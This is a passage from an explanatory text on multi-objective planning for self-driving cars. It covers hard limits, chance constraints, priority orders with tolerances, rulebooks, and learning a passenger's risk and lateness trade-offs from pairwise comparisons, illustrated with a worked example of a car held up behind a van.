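Many people would object to a car accepting a higher risk of crashing in return for a faster trip, whatever the exchange rate. They would rather have the designer set a limit on risk and let the car save time and smooth the ride only within that limit. Engineers design lifts this way, requiring the cable to meet a strength standard and never trading that strength for a more comfortable ride.

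A *hard limit* of this kind can select plans that a weighted sum can't. For example, a car that minimizes lateness subject to a limit of 6 crashes per 10 million manoeuvres chooses B (edging out and passing slowly).

### Limits on averages and on probabilities

The usual model for policies with limits is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It minimizes the expected total of one objective and limits the expected totals of the others. With one limit, d, on risk, the problem is to

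minimize E[Σ γᵗ lateness(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ risk(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

This is the epsilon-constraint method applied to policies instead of plans.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad event instead, for example

P(delay > 10 minutes) ≤ 0.05.

A plan can meet one kind of limit and fail the other. For example, a route that is an hour late on one trip in twelve and on time otherwise meets a 5-minute limit on expected delay but fails this chance constraint. For crashes, the two limits are equivalent if a trip ends at the first crash and there is no discount, because the expected number of crashes then equals the probability of a crash.

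A limit on a whole trip also lets the car choose where to take its risks. Suppose a trip passes 20 vans and the limit is 100 crashes per 10 million trips. If the designer splits this evenly, the limit is 5 crashes per van, which is too low for B or C (passing promptly), so the car waits every time. If the car can divide the limit as it likes, it can pass ten vans promptly and wait behind the other ten, which totals 10 × 9 + 10 × 1 = 100.

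### The price of a limit

A limit seems to avoid exchange rates, but it has one of its own. Leave discomfort aside and suppose the car may use C for a fraction q of vans and A (waiting) for the rest. Its risk is 1 + 8q and its lateness is 40 − 36q. One extra unit of allowed risk lets the car raise q by 1/8, which cuts lateness by 36/8, or 4.5 points. That is 450,000 late arrivals for each crash. A designer who sets the limit at 5 instead of 6 therefore accepts 450,000 more late arrivals to prevent one crash. (The earlier figure of 425,000 was lower because it also counted the discomfort of passing.)

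This rate is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the limit, usually written λ. Instead of enforcing the limit directly, an algorithm can charge the car λ for each unit of risk and minimize

lateness + λ × (risk − d).

The car always passes if λ is below 4.5 and always waits if it is above 4.5. A common method is to run the policy, raise λ if the risk is over the limit, lower it if the risk is under, and repeat. λ then settles around 4.5, where A, C and all their mixtures tie. λ gives the weight on risk, but only the limit determines how often the car passes. This is why such a weight can exist even though, as Skalse and Abate proved, no single Markov reward ranks all policies as a limit does.

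If the car has to use the same plan every time, the lowest achievable lateness falls in steps as the limit rises. It is 40 for limits from 1 to just under 6, 25 from 6 to just under 9, and 4 once the limit reaches 9. Raising the limit from 6 to 8 therefore doesn't reduce lateness, while raising it from 8 to 9 reduces it by 21 points.

A weight fixes the exchange rate between lateness and risk and lets the risk vary from street to street, while a limit fixes the risk and lets the exchange rate vary. Suppose vans on a second street stay longer, so that waiting there has a lateness of 80. Under the limit, avoiding one unit of risk on that street adds 76/8, or 9.5, points of lateness, compared with 4.5 on the first street. If both streets have equally many vans, moving one unit of allowed risk from the first street to the second leaves the number of crashes the same and saves 5 points of lateness.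 Someone who cares only about total crashes and total lateness should therefore want the same exchange rate everywhere. But the people on the second street would then face more danger because their deliveries take longer, and a designer who thinks that unfair has a reason to keep the limits equal.

### Priority orders

Under a *priority order*, no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. If risk comes first, lateness second and discomfort third, the car picks plan A, even if A makes every passenger late, because no other plan has a risk as low as 1.

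No formula that scores each plan with a single number can reproduce this order when costs can take any value from zero up. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic proof in 1954, and Razzaq and colleagues restate it for motion planning. Suppose such a formula exists and lower scores are better.

1. For any level of risk, compare a plan with a lateness of 0 to one with a lateness of 1. The first is better, so its score is lower, and there is a gap between the two scores.
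2. Every plan with a higher risk is worse than both of these, so the gap for a higher risk lies entirely above this one. Gaps for different risks therefore never overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), because there are fractions between any two numbers. Choose one fraction from each gap.
4. Each level of risk now has a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, as Georg Cantor proved in the 19th century, so this is impossible.

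The proof fails for whole numbers, and there large weights do the job. If every cost is a whole number from 0 to 100, the designer can use

score = 10,201 × risk + 101 × lateness + discomfort.

One unit of risk adds 10,201 points, while the worst possible lateness and discomfort together add only 10,200. In general, with N objectives and penalties from 0 to M, the weight on objective i is (M + 1)^(N − i). These weights no longer guarantee that risk takes priority if risks can differ by a tenth of a unit. They also grow quickly as objectives are added. With nine objectives, the largest weight is about 10¹⁶, too large for ordinary computer arithmetic to register a difference of 1 in the last objective.

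Razzaq and colleagues conclude that no weighted sum or weighted maximum can guarantee the best plan under a priority order. This holds when the weights are chosen without knowing the plans. For a known, finite list of plans, large enough weights always select the top plan. In the example, any weight on risk above 4.25 selects A when the other weights are 1.

Continuous costs cause a more practical problem. Two plans almost never have exactly the same risk, so the second objective almost never affects the choice, and the priority order amounts to minimizing risk alone.

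### Tolerances

The usual remedy is to treat small differences as ties. The planner finds the lowest risk, keeps every plan within some tolerance of it, and picks the one with the lowest lateness. For the blocked lane, the lowest risk is 1:

| Tolerance on risk | Plans that remain | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 5 | A, B, E | B |
| 8 | A, B, C, E | C |

Each of the three rules leads to a different plan, though the designer may describe them all as "safety first". The tolerance determines the trade-off between objectives, just as a weight would.

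The planner has to compare every plan with the safest one, because comparing plans in pairs can produce a cycle. With a tolerance of 5, A and B tie on risk, so B wins because it is less late. B and C also tie on risk, and C beats B for the same reason. But A and C differ in risk by 8, so A beats C because it is safer. Comparing every plan with the safest one removes the cycle, but the choice then depends on which other plans are available. If the car could no longer wait, A and E would drop out, the risk cutoff would rise from 6 to 11, and the car would switch from B to C.

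With two objectives, a tolerance can do only limited damage compared with a strict priority order. The first cost rises by at most the tolerance, and the second is no worse than under the strict order. With three objectives, Razzaq and colleagues show that the last cost can be arbitrarily bad. Here is an invented example:

| | Risk | Lateness | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth route | 1.0 | 10 | 1 |
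| Rough route | 1.1 | 7 | 10 |

Under a strict priority order, the car picks the smooth route because it has the lower risk. With tolerances of 0.2 on risk and 2 on lateness, both routes pass the risk test. The lowest lateness is 7, so the lateness test removes any route above 9, including the smooth one. The car then takes the rough route, however uncomfortable it is.

This is a failure if the tolerances were only meant to approximate a strict order. But a designer who doesn't care about 0.1 units of risk, and ranks punctuality above comfort, should accept the rough route. A risk tolerance of 0.05 would bring back the smooth route here, but a designer who hasn't seen the routes can't know how small the tolerance has to be.

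### Searching with priorities and limits

Razzaq and colleagues built two planners, LEXSST for priority orders and COSST for limits. Like their POSST algorithm, both grow a tree of random trajectories, but they keep fewer of them. In each neighbourhood, LEXSST keeps the non-dominated points whose highest-priority cost is within a tolerance of the lowest there. COSST keeps those whose costs so far are within the limits plus a small allowance, which is needed because random trajectories only approximate the ideal one. COSST can safely drop a trajectory that exceeds the limits by more than this allowance, since costs never fall along a trajectory.

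LEXSST builds on SST, a single-objective planner. In the first test, the top priority was to stay as far from obstacles as possible, and the second was to keep the path short. Over 100 runs of 10 seconds each, the two planners achieved similar clearance. LEXSST's paths were close to the shortest possible, while SST's varied widely in length.

The second test had two corridors, one slightly wider and the other shorter. Razzaq and colleagues gave clearance a weight of 1 and tried two small weights on length. With 0.01, path lengths still varied widely, and with 0.05, the planner tended to take the narrower corridor. LEXSST consistently took the wider one and found short paths through it. The researchers conclude that no fixed weight is reliable, but they tested only two, and a weight between them might have worked here. A stronger argument for LEXSST is that it needed no search for a weight,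 though it did need a tolerance.

COSST's main test was a narrow passage where the planner had to minimize path length while limiting its exposure to a penalized area. SST found a valid path in 11 of 100 runs, and COSST found one in all 100. SST keeps only the shortest path to each neighbourhood, which in this test ran through the penalized area and used up most of the exposure limit before reaching the passage. More time didn't help SST because it still discarded longer paths with less exposure. A graph search with limits has to keep several paths to each junction for the same reason.

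LEXSST's guarantees cover only two objectives because of the problem with tolerances described above. For three or more, Razzaq and colleagues suggest approximating the whole front with POSST and choosing a plan from it. In the LEXSST tests, as in the POSST tests, the obstacles stood still and the planners had 10 to 30 seconds.

### Rulebooks for driving

Real driving involves far more than three objectives, and a designer may not want to rank all of them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used in its self-driving cars. A *rule* is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement. A *rulebook* is a set of rules in which, for any two, one may have priority over the other, both may have equal rank, or they may be left unranked. One outcome is at least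 as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less.

A rulebook with no priorities reduces to ordinary dominance, and one with a complete ranking is a priority order, but most lie in between. Suppose a designer treats any risk up to 6 as acceptable and puts risk above lateness and discomfort, without ranking those two. A, B and E all satisfy the risk rule. Between any two of them, the one with less lateness has more discomfort, so the rulebook leaves all three. Ranking lateness above discomfort would then select B, and the reverse ranking would select E.

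Censi and colleagues tested their planner on a similar choice, in which a car's top priority was to get past a stationary vehicle. The planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle when the ranking was reversed.

In another test, the car could not avoid a collision. It was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s² when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. When the rulebook counted all collisions equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to brake and so a lower impact speed. When the rulebook ranked collisions for which the car was at fault above those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there. Under this second rulebook, the car takes a harder impact to avoid being at fault,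 and because the priority is strict, it would do so however much harder the impact was.

NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", sorted into roughly a dozen ranked groups. Twelve groups can be ranked in about 479 million ways, which is too many to try them all. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts from a default ranking of groups and swaps priorities step by step to better match people's judgements of sample trajectories. A search like this can stop at a ranking that no single swap improves, even if a better ranking exists.

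The original rulebooks compare outcomes that have already happened. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends them to planning by giving each rule a risk measure ρ and a threshold. A plan's violation of the rule is then

max(ρ(violation) − threshold, 0).

The measure can be an average, a worst case or a conditional value at risk, and each rule can use a different one. A chance constraint on safety with one other objective ranked below it is a special case.

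In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement. If the car slows down, some of them may take this as an invitation to cross.

| Plan | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Impact speed if one does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 15 m/s |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | No collision |
| Keep speed and move over 1 metre | 0.1% | No collision |

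The car's first priority is avoiding collisions, then keeping to the lane, then traffic flow and comfort. If the limit on collision risk allows a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed, since that breaks no other rule. With a stricter limit, it brakes hard or moves over, depending on how far it is allowed to leave its lane.

Suppose another designer instead limits the worst possible impact to 14 m/s. If moving over by a metre breaks the lane rule, the car slows gently, which makes a collision ten times as likely as it would be if the car kept its speed. Both designers put collisions first, but they measure them differently. Moving over looks better in this table than it might on a road, because the example has no oncoming traffic. In the Romanian incident that inspired the example, a Tesla swerved around a person who had fallen, and the Tesla hit an oncoming car.

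*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm for computing policies under such rulebooks. The algorithm divides the possible policies into boxes and calculates bounds for each box from the fastest rate at which each risk can change. Starting with the top rule, it discards boxes that can't contain a best policy, then moves down to the next rule.

The driving test was a simulated merge between two cars on a highway. The rules concerned collisions, hard braking by the car behind, the time gap to other cars, and comfort, in that order. The starting trajectory broke the braking and comfort rules. In about 50 milliseconds, the algorithm found a trajectory that met the first three rules and reduced the comfort violation from 0.60 to 0.40. That excludes the time spent estimating risk, which took about 370 evaluations. Each evaluation used 200 simulations, except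 those for comfort. The bounds are less certain than in theory because they relied on sampled estimates of how fast the risks change.

### When the rules conflict

A hard limit that no plan can meet leaves the planner without an answer. Rulebooks avoid this by having the car pick the least bad outcome when every outcome is bad. This requires rules that measure the size of a violation. If a speed rule records only whether the car broke the limit, then when the car has to speed, speeding briefly counts the same as speeding for longer.

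Wu and Lyu keep hard limits but let the planner relax some of them. They write the rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "always stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian". Each rule has a *robustness* score, which is positive when the car meets the rule with room to spare and negative when it breaks the rule. In this example, the score is the smallest distance minus 2. The first stage finds the smallest total relaxation:

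minimize δ₁ + δ₂ + ... subject to robustnessᵢ ≥ −δᵢ for each negotiable rule i,

with robustness of at least 0 for every non-negotiable rule. The second stage allows somewhat more relaxation than this minimum and looks for non-dominated plans. Its objectives are the risks to different road users, each calculated as

risk to a road user = probability of collision × severity × vulnerability.

In one simulation, an ambulance comes up behind the car at a junction, parked vehicles prevent the car from pulling over, and a pedestrian starts to cross. The car could satisfy the relaxed rules by accelerating past the pedestrian on the left, steering right without braking, or braking abruptly and stopping in the pedestrian's path with the ambulance close behind. Wu and Lyu's method rejects all three as dominated and instead turns the car gradually left while slowing smoothly.

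In the other simulation, an out-of-control vehicle approaches a car waiting at a red light. The first stage alone moves the car only slightly into the emergency lane, since that is the smallest violation. The second stage makes the car accelerate and move further into the lane, breaking that rule more to reduce the risk of being hit. This is good evidence that the smallest rule violation is not always the safest choice.

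The first stage also contains hidden weights. It adds up distances, so a metre less space for a cyclist counts the same as a metre of intrusion into the emergency lane. In both simulations, the only hard limit was to stay within the drivable area, so a car could not mount an empty pavement to avoid a pedestrian. The planner could relax the required distances to people and vehicles. The tests allowed an extra relaxation of 4, enough to waive two 2-metre distance rules completely, so keeping the car away from people depended mostly on the risk estimates.

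A pedestrian has a vulnerability score of 0.91 and an ambulance 0.30, but these scores don't affect which plans are non-dominated, because they only multiply each objective by a constant. Wu and Lyu then pick the plan on the front that is closest to what a standard controller would do, so they divide the risk between the pedestrian and the ambulance without considering either of them.

Wu and Lyu object that fixed priorities prevent the car from adapting its trade-offs to the situation. The Pareto front shows these trade-offs, but someone still has to supply a better rule for choosing among them.

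### Parked cars and unused safety margins

If staying at home counts as a plan with no risk, a car that gives safety absolute priority will never leave. This is partly because the plan's risk leaves out harms such as blocking an ambulance or being hit from behind while stationary. Counting these harms may make moving the safer choice, but a strict order would still keep the car behind the van all day to avoid 0.01 crashes per 10 million manoeuvres. Priority orders make more sense for rules that a plan either keeps or breaks, such as stopping at a red light, because many plans then tie and lower objectives can decide between them.

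Limits avoid this problem but ignore how far below the limit a plan lies. Wongpiromsarn regards this as an advantage, because once a plan is safe enough, the choice can depend on the other rules. However, the choice of threshold then becomes very important. In the merging test, the collision rule allowed an average overlap between vehicles of up to 1.5 centimetres over the worst 5% of simulations, or 10 out of 200. A trajectory would pass if it overlapped another car by 15 centimetres in one simulation and never touched it in the others. The starting trajectory already met this threshold, so the algorithm did not try to reduce the risk of collision further. The rule for a three-second gap also allowed an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst 10% of simulations.

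The same thing can happen at the van. Suppose the limit on risk is 6 and A's lateness is 26 instead of 40. The car still chooses B because B's lateness is lower, at 25. It therefore accepts five more crashes to avoid 100,000 late arrivals, or one more crash for every 20,000 late arrivals avoided. Yet it would reject a plan with a risk of 6.1 even if that plan made nobody late.

A designer can correct this by keeping the limit and also weighting risk below it. With a weight of 2 on risk and 1 on lateness, B has the lowest total of the plans within the limit, at 37, compared with 42 for A and 51 for E. If A's lateness falls to 26, its total drops to 28 and the car waits. The designer then has to justify two numbers, the limit of 6 and a rate of 200,000 late arrivals per crash.

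## Using a passenger's preferences to choose one plan

Limits and priorities often leave the car with more than one acceptable plan. If the limit on risk is 9 crashes per 10 million manoeuvres, plans A (waiting), B (edging out and passing slowly), C (passing promptly) and E (waiting longer and pulling away gently) all meet it. The car can then use the passenger's preferences to pick one.

The car can ask for the passenger's preferences before planning, after planning, or in a dialogue. Before planning, the passenger fills in some settings once, but has to state trade-offs without knowing their consequences. After planning, the passenger sees the real options, but even four plans scored on three objectives give 12 numbers to compare. In a dialogue, the passenger answers simple questions such as "A or C?" and the car infers the preferences, but there may be dozens of questions, and the car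 can misread the answers. The car could also avoid asking by copying the way the passenger drives.

### Copying the passenger's own driving

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people prefer a car that drives as they do. Fifteen students drove through 14 traffic situations in a simulator. In a later session they rode as passengers through six of these situations, which the researchers combined into four tasks. The simulated car drove each task in four styles: the participant's own recorded driving, an aggressive style, a defensive style and another participant's driving. The participants did not know that one of the styles was their own.

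Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a style different from their own in at least one task. Yet in each task, 80% to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, and 46% to 67% failed to recognize which style was actually closest. One participant, riding with their own recorded driving, said that the car left more room than they would have.

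The preference for defensive driving was clear in only two of the four tasks, and in one task the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The group was small and young, and the simulator didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the braking.

In the later simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also, only some participants preferred a style like their own. Most preferred a passive style that adapted the car's lane position to oncoming traffic. Participants again misjudged how they drove. However, only 47% clearly noticed differences between the styles, so some of the preferences may have been weak. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which a hidden human driver posed as the automated system and participants trusted a defensive style more. *MAVERIC* therefore treats the user's own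 style as a starting point and adjusts it.

The car can make a first guess from a recording of the passenger's driving, but it still has to ask how the passenger wants to be driven.

### Stating preferences before planning

The most direct method is to let the passenger set the weights, perhaps with three sliders. Depending on the sliders, the car will choose A, C or E, but never B. The passenger also has to know the units, because the meaning of a weight depends on them. (Commercial driving modes avoid this by offering a few named settings.)

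Passengers can picture distances more easily than weights. *Personalized Autonomous Driving via Optimal Control with Clearance Constraints from Questionnaires* (Lim, Kim and Kim, 2026) asks passengers how much room they want between their car and others. Each question specifies the other vehicle's size, lane and manoeuvre, whether it is in front or behind, which vehicle is faster, and what the passenger's own car is doing, for up to 216 combinations. The passenger answers in steps of 5 metres or says "I don't care".

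The planner turns these answers into limits on the car's position. It has a list of 32 strategies, such as moving to the right, ahead of one car and behind another. It computes a trajectory for each strategy that fits the current traffic, then picks the one that keeps the speed closest to 60 km/h.

Lim and colleagues tested the planner in simulated two-lane traffic moving at 45 km/h. With gaps of 15 metres between vehicles, the car kept the preferred distances 100% of the time. Two other planners kept them 52% and 57% of the time, which is unsurprising because they didn't know the preferences. The effect on speed is more informative. The car averaged 12.5 m/s, about a quarter slower than the other two, because it rarely had room to overtake. With gaps of 25 metres, keeping the distances reduced its speed by only about 3%.

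No passengers took part in these tests. Someone filled in the questionnaire in the role of a type of driver, such as aggressive or conservative. The results show that the planner can follow the answers, but not that people would enjoy the ride. Passengers might also change their preferred distances after learning that these reduce speed by a quarter, and a questionnaire completed beforehand can't capture that.

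### Choosing from the front

If the front is small, the car can show the passenger every plan on it. Hayes and colleagues recommend more elaborate methods when the front is large, the simplest being a short menu of plans that differ from one another. The method by Botros and colleagues for choosing weights can produce such a menu. Because it relies on weighted sums, it would offer A, C and E for the blocked lane, two of which are ways of waiting. If the designer instead rescales each cost from 0 to 1 across the four non-dominated plans and picks the three that are farthest apart, the menu is B, C and either A or E.

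A passenger can also name a *target point*, meaning a desired value for each cost. Earlier, a target of 5 for risk, 20 for lateness and 3 for discomfort led to B under the weighted maximum. If the passenger has no target in mind, the car can use the lowest value of each cost among the plans, here (1, 4, 1), and choose the plan closest to it. The choice depends on how the designer measures closeness:

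| Measure | Closest plan |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance in the original units | C |
| Straight-line distance after rescaling each cost from 0 to 1 | A |
| Largest gap on any one cost after rescaling | B |

The passenger may never learn that the designer made this decision. A target can also be too modest. All four plans are better than the target (10, 50, 5) on every objective, but a rule that minimizes straight-line distance in the original units picks E only because E is closest to that target. A better rule counts only the amounts by which a plan falls short of the target, and uses a second criterion to choose among plans that meet it.

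Some designers choose the *knee* of the front, where it bends most sharply. Moving away from a knee in either direction gives up a lot on one objective for a small gain on another. For risk and lateness, the knee is the plan farthest below a straight line from A to C. At B's risk of 6, the line is at a lateness of 17.5. B's lateness is 25, so B lies above the line and this front has no knee. If B's lateness were 10, B would be the knee. Moving from A to B would then reduce lateness by 6 points per unit of added risk, and moving from B to C would reduce it by only 2.

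This rule needs no input from the passenger, but it is equivalent to minimizing a weighted sum. The plan farthest below the line is the one with the lowest total when risk has a weight of 4.5 and lateness a weight of 1. The rule therefore can't select an unsupported plan, and the two ends of the front set its exchange rate between risk and lateness. If the van stayed longer, the weight on risk would rise even though the passenger's preferences hadn't changed.

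Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, suggest showing users the front as a curve. One of their curves plots route length against the passenger's trust in the car on arrival. To predict trust, they had 100 people watch online videos of a car meeting a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck, and give a rating after each one. They then planned routes with 101 weightings of distance and trust. The results included a short route, a longer one with more trust on arrival, and a compromise between them.

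Nobody has shown that passengers can use this curve. Sheng and colleagues tested 22 people in a driving simulator but never showed them the curve. Half rode one route and half rode another, and a single reward produced both routes. The routes had the same three incidents in opposite orders. People who met the truck first and the pedestrian last generally trusted the car more and took over the driving less often, which is some evidence that the order of events affects trust.

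Maximizing trust is also questionable. Sheng and colleagues warn that trusting automation too much can be fatal, and their model assumed that the car always handled incidents safely. With a less reliable car, a route that raised trust could make the passenger less safe.

### Learning from comparisons

In a dialogue, the car starts with several possible sets of weights and uses the passenger's answers to estimate which are more likely. Suppose it starts with two sets of weights for risk, lateness and discomfort, (6, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1), each with probability 1/2. The car asks the passenger to choose between A and C, and the passenger picks C.

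People don't always choose the plan with the lower total, so the car needs a model of their mistakes. The usual one is the logistic model:

P(C over A) = 1 / (1 + exp[s × (total of C − total of A)]),

where s is the *sensitivity*, or how reliably the passenger notices a difference. With s = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Weighting | Total of A | Total of C | Chance of picking C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 1) | 48 | 62 | 0.20 |
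| (2, 1, 1) | 44 | 26 | 0.86 |

By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the second weighting is

0.5 × 0.86 / (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.81.

The car now gives the highest probability to the weighting (2, 1, 1), under which C is the best plan. A real system would consider many more weightings but update the probability of each in the same way.

The result depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity, s. With s = 0.01, the same answer would raise the probability of the second weighting only to 0.54. With s = 1, it would raise it above 0.99999, so a single accidental tap could commit the car to the wrong preference.

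*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) tried the approach with real people and a simulated car. Seventy comparisons were enough to learn safe and sensible driving, but this was for one scenario in which the speed was fixed and the car controlled only the steering. Few passengers would answer 70 questions during a taxi ride, though they might do so over many trips.

### Choosing the next question

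Since each answer says so little, the car should choose its questions carefully. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, pick the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the car knew the preferences.

The first term favours questions whose answer the car can't predict. The second favours questions that the passenger can answer with confidence. After the passenger has picked C over A, the expected gains for the four non-dominated plans are:

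| Question | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| A or C, again | 0.22 |
| C or E | 0.10 |
| A or B | 0.09 |
| B or E | 0.04 |
| B or C | 0.03 |
| A or E | 0.01 |

The car gives B a 51% chance of being the answer to "A or B?", so it can hardly predict what the passenger will say. But A and B have similar totals (44 and 40.5) under the more likely weighting, so the passenger's answer would be largely a matter of chance and the car would learn little from it.

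Repeating "A or C?" has the highest gain only because the model treats each answer as a fresh opportunity for error. A real passenger would probably just repeat the first answer, so the car should ask "C or E?" instead. If the passenger picks C, the probability of (2, 1, 1) rises to 0.88, and if they pick E, it falls to 0.40. (A question about D and E would have a gain of 0.25 bits. A plan can be useful in a question even if the car should never drive it.)

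*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) compared information gain with an older method, *volume removal*, which is designed to eliminate as many possible weightings as it can. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method. Volume removal sometimes showed people two options they couldn't tell apart. Participants found the information-gain questions easier and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them, including in a driving task. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially among the early questions.

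The form of the question also matters. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people found it slightly easier to choose between two options, with "About Equal" as a third answer, than to mark the strength of their preference on a scale, though both methods led to similar results. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) combined comparisons with questions about individual features of the driving. Such questions could help if a passenger picked A over E, because A is better on both risk and lateness and the choice alone doesn't show which one mattered. They wouldn't help if the passenger picked C over A, because lateness is the only possible reason for that choice.

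A car can also ask only when the answer would change what it does. If the car behind the van could no longer wait, both weightings would choose C, so there would be no reason to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) does this during the drive, for example by asking whether to slow down or overtake. In a user study, participants rated the results higher on every measure than when the car asked at random. The improvement over a car that asked whenever it was uncertain was statistically significant on only one of those measures.

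### A passenger who likes B best

This method can fail if the passenger's preferences don't fit a weighted sum. Suppose the car starts again with the same two weightings, and a passenger who likes B best picks B over A and then B over C. The probability of both answers is 0.07 under (6, 1, 1) and 0.11 under (2, 1, 1). The car therefore raises the probability of the second weighting to 0.61 and chooses C, which the passenger rejected. If the passenger gives the same two answers four more times, that probability rises to 0.91, which favors the wrong plan even more strongly.

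Adding more weightings doesn't help because, as we saw, A or C always has a lower total than B, so at least one of the two answers must look like a mistake. With any set of positive weights, the probability of the pair is below 25%, the chance of getting it from two coin tosses. If the car also estimates the passenger's sensitivity, it will conclude that they are answering at random. A passenger who keeps giving the same answers is clearly not doing that, so a designer who sees this pattern should suspect the weighted sum.

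Tests on simulated passengers can miss this problem. Botros and colleagues tested their menus on simulated users, who each answered ten questions, always according to a hidden weighted sum. The menus of differing plans led to nearly optimal choices, while menus from evenly spread weights sometimes contained no plan close to what the user wanted. This is good evidence for the menus of differing plans, but none of the simulated users could have preferred B, because their preferences were all weighted sums.

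Bıyık and colleagues avoid the problem by learning a flexible curve, called a *Gaussian process*, instead of a set of weights. In their user study, people compared pairs of shots to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. A learner limited to weighted sums mostly failed unless the person's favourite target was near the edge.

A flexible learner may need more answers from the passenger because it has more to learn. A few odd answers might also lead it to infer that the passenger likes being late. Hayes and colleagues describe a way to prevent this by adding artificial data in which improving one objective, with the others unchanged, never makes a plan worse.

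### When the passenger answers "I can't compare them"

A passenger who can't choose between A and C doesn't necessarily think they are equally good. Learning systems commonly discard these undecided answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) keeps them because they show where the objectives conflict.

Their model allows four answers. For two objectives, let x and y be the first plan's advantage on each, with a negative number if it is worse. Each answer gets a score:

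- First plan better: (x + y) / 2
- Second plan better: −(x + y) / 2
- Equally good: α
- Can't compare: γ|x − y| / √2 + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants α and β represent how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ represents how strongly they react to conflict.

Suppose one crash per 10 million counts as 0.45 and one point of lateness as 0.1. Compared with A, C is worse by 3.6 on risk and better by 3.6 on lateness. With α = 0.1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the passenger says "can't compare" with 80% probability. C is better than the swerve D on both objectives, so when comparing those two, the passenger's most likely answer is that C is better.

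The method has limits, which Drago and colleagues prove. With two objectives, the answers identify each objective except for its name and for how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives would produce the same answers. This matters less for a car that already measures risk, lateness and discomfort separately. But there is a second difficulty, which is that the learning algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. The resulting error can be larger when people say "can't compare" more often, and more data doesn't remove it. (For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a way round this.)

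The work is theoretical, with an illustration in a simple grid world and no human participants.

### Changing preferences

The learning example assumes the passenger has one fixed set of weights. A commuter who picks C over A on five working days may prefer A at the weekend. The car would then need five opposite answers before it rated (6, 1, 1) as more likely than (2, 1, 1). Discounting older answers would speed this up, but the car would forget the weekday preferences by Monday.

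A better solution is to learn separate preferences for different kinds of trip, or to ask the passenger the purpose of the trip at the start. The differences between tasks in the experiment by Basu and colleagues suggest that preferences also depend on traffic conditions. If the car has stored the Pareto front, or has a policy that takes weights as an input, it can act on a new preference immediately.

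Hayes and colleagues also recommend letting people review their choice before the car carries it out, which may show that an objective is missing. In their example, a city plans its traffic to reduce total pollution, then sees from a map that pollution is high around a school. The city should then treat pollution near schools as a separate objective.

### Judging small risks

Of the three objectives, risk is the hardest for passengers to judge. Here are four ways to describe the difference between A and C:

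- C adds 8 crashes per 10 million manoeuvres.
- C is nine times as risky as A.
- The chance of a crash rises from 0.00001% to 0.00009%.
- Someone who passes two vans a day for 50 years has about a 3% higher chance of a crash with C.

These are all correct, but "nine times as risky" sounds alarming and "0.00009%" sounds negligible. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people tend either to ignore very unlikely events or to give them too much weight. A passenger's answer may therefore depend on which description the car uses.

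Showing people the two manoeuvres doesn't solve this. They can see how long the car waits and how sharply it turns, but they can't see a crash risk of 9 in 10 million. They can also see how close the car comes to other vehicles, and Bıyık and colleagues suggest using the smallest such distance as one feature for learning driving preferences. A weight learned this way measures how dangerous the driving looks. A close pass at walking speed may look worse than a fast one with more room, even if the fast one is more likely to kill someone.

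A designer can check whether a passenger's answers about risk are consistent by asking about the same trade-off at two scales. Suppose a passenger would accept 2 extra crashes per 10 million for a 9-point reduction in lateness. At the same exchange rate, the passenger should require a 90-point reduction to accept 20 extra crashes. If the passenger would accept them for only 18 points, the implied weight on risk falls from 4.5 to 0.9. With weights of 1 on the other objectives, the car would wait under the first weight and pass under the second.

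## Which trade-offs the passenger may decide

A passenger who chooses a rough ride bears the discomfort, and one who chooses a slow ride is usually the only person who arrives late. But a crash can also hurt cyclists, pedestrians and people in other cars, who gain nothing from the passenger arriving on time. The table of five plans gives a single figure for risk, so it doesn't show how much of that risk falls on the passenger and how much on others.

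### Splitting risk by who bears it

Suppose the designer counts crashes that hurt the car's occupants separately from crashes that hurt anyone else. The figures below are invented, and each plan's two risks add up to its earlier total.

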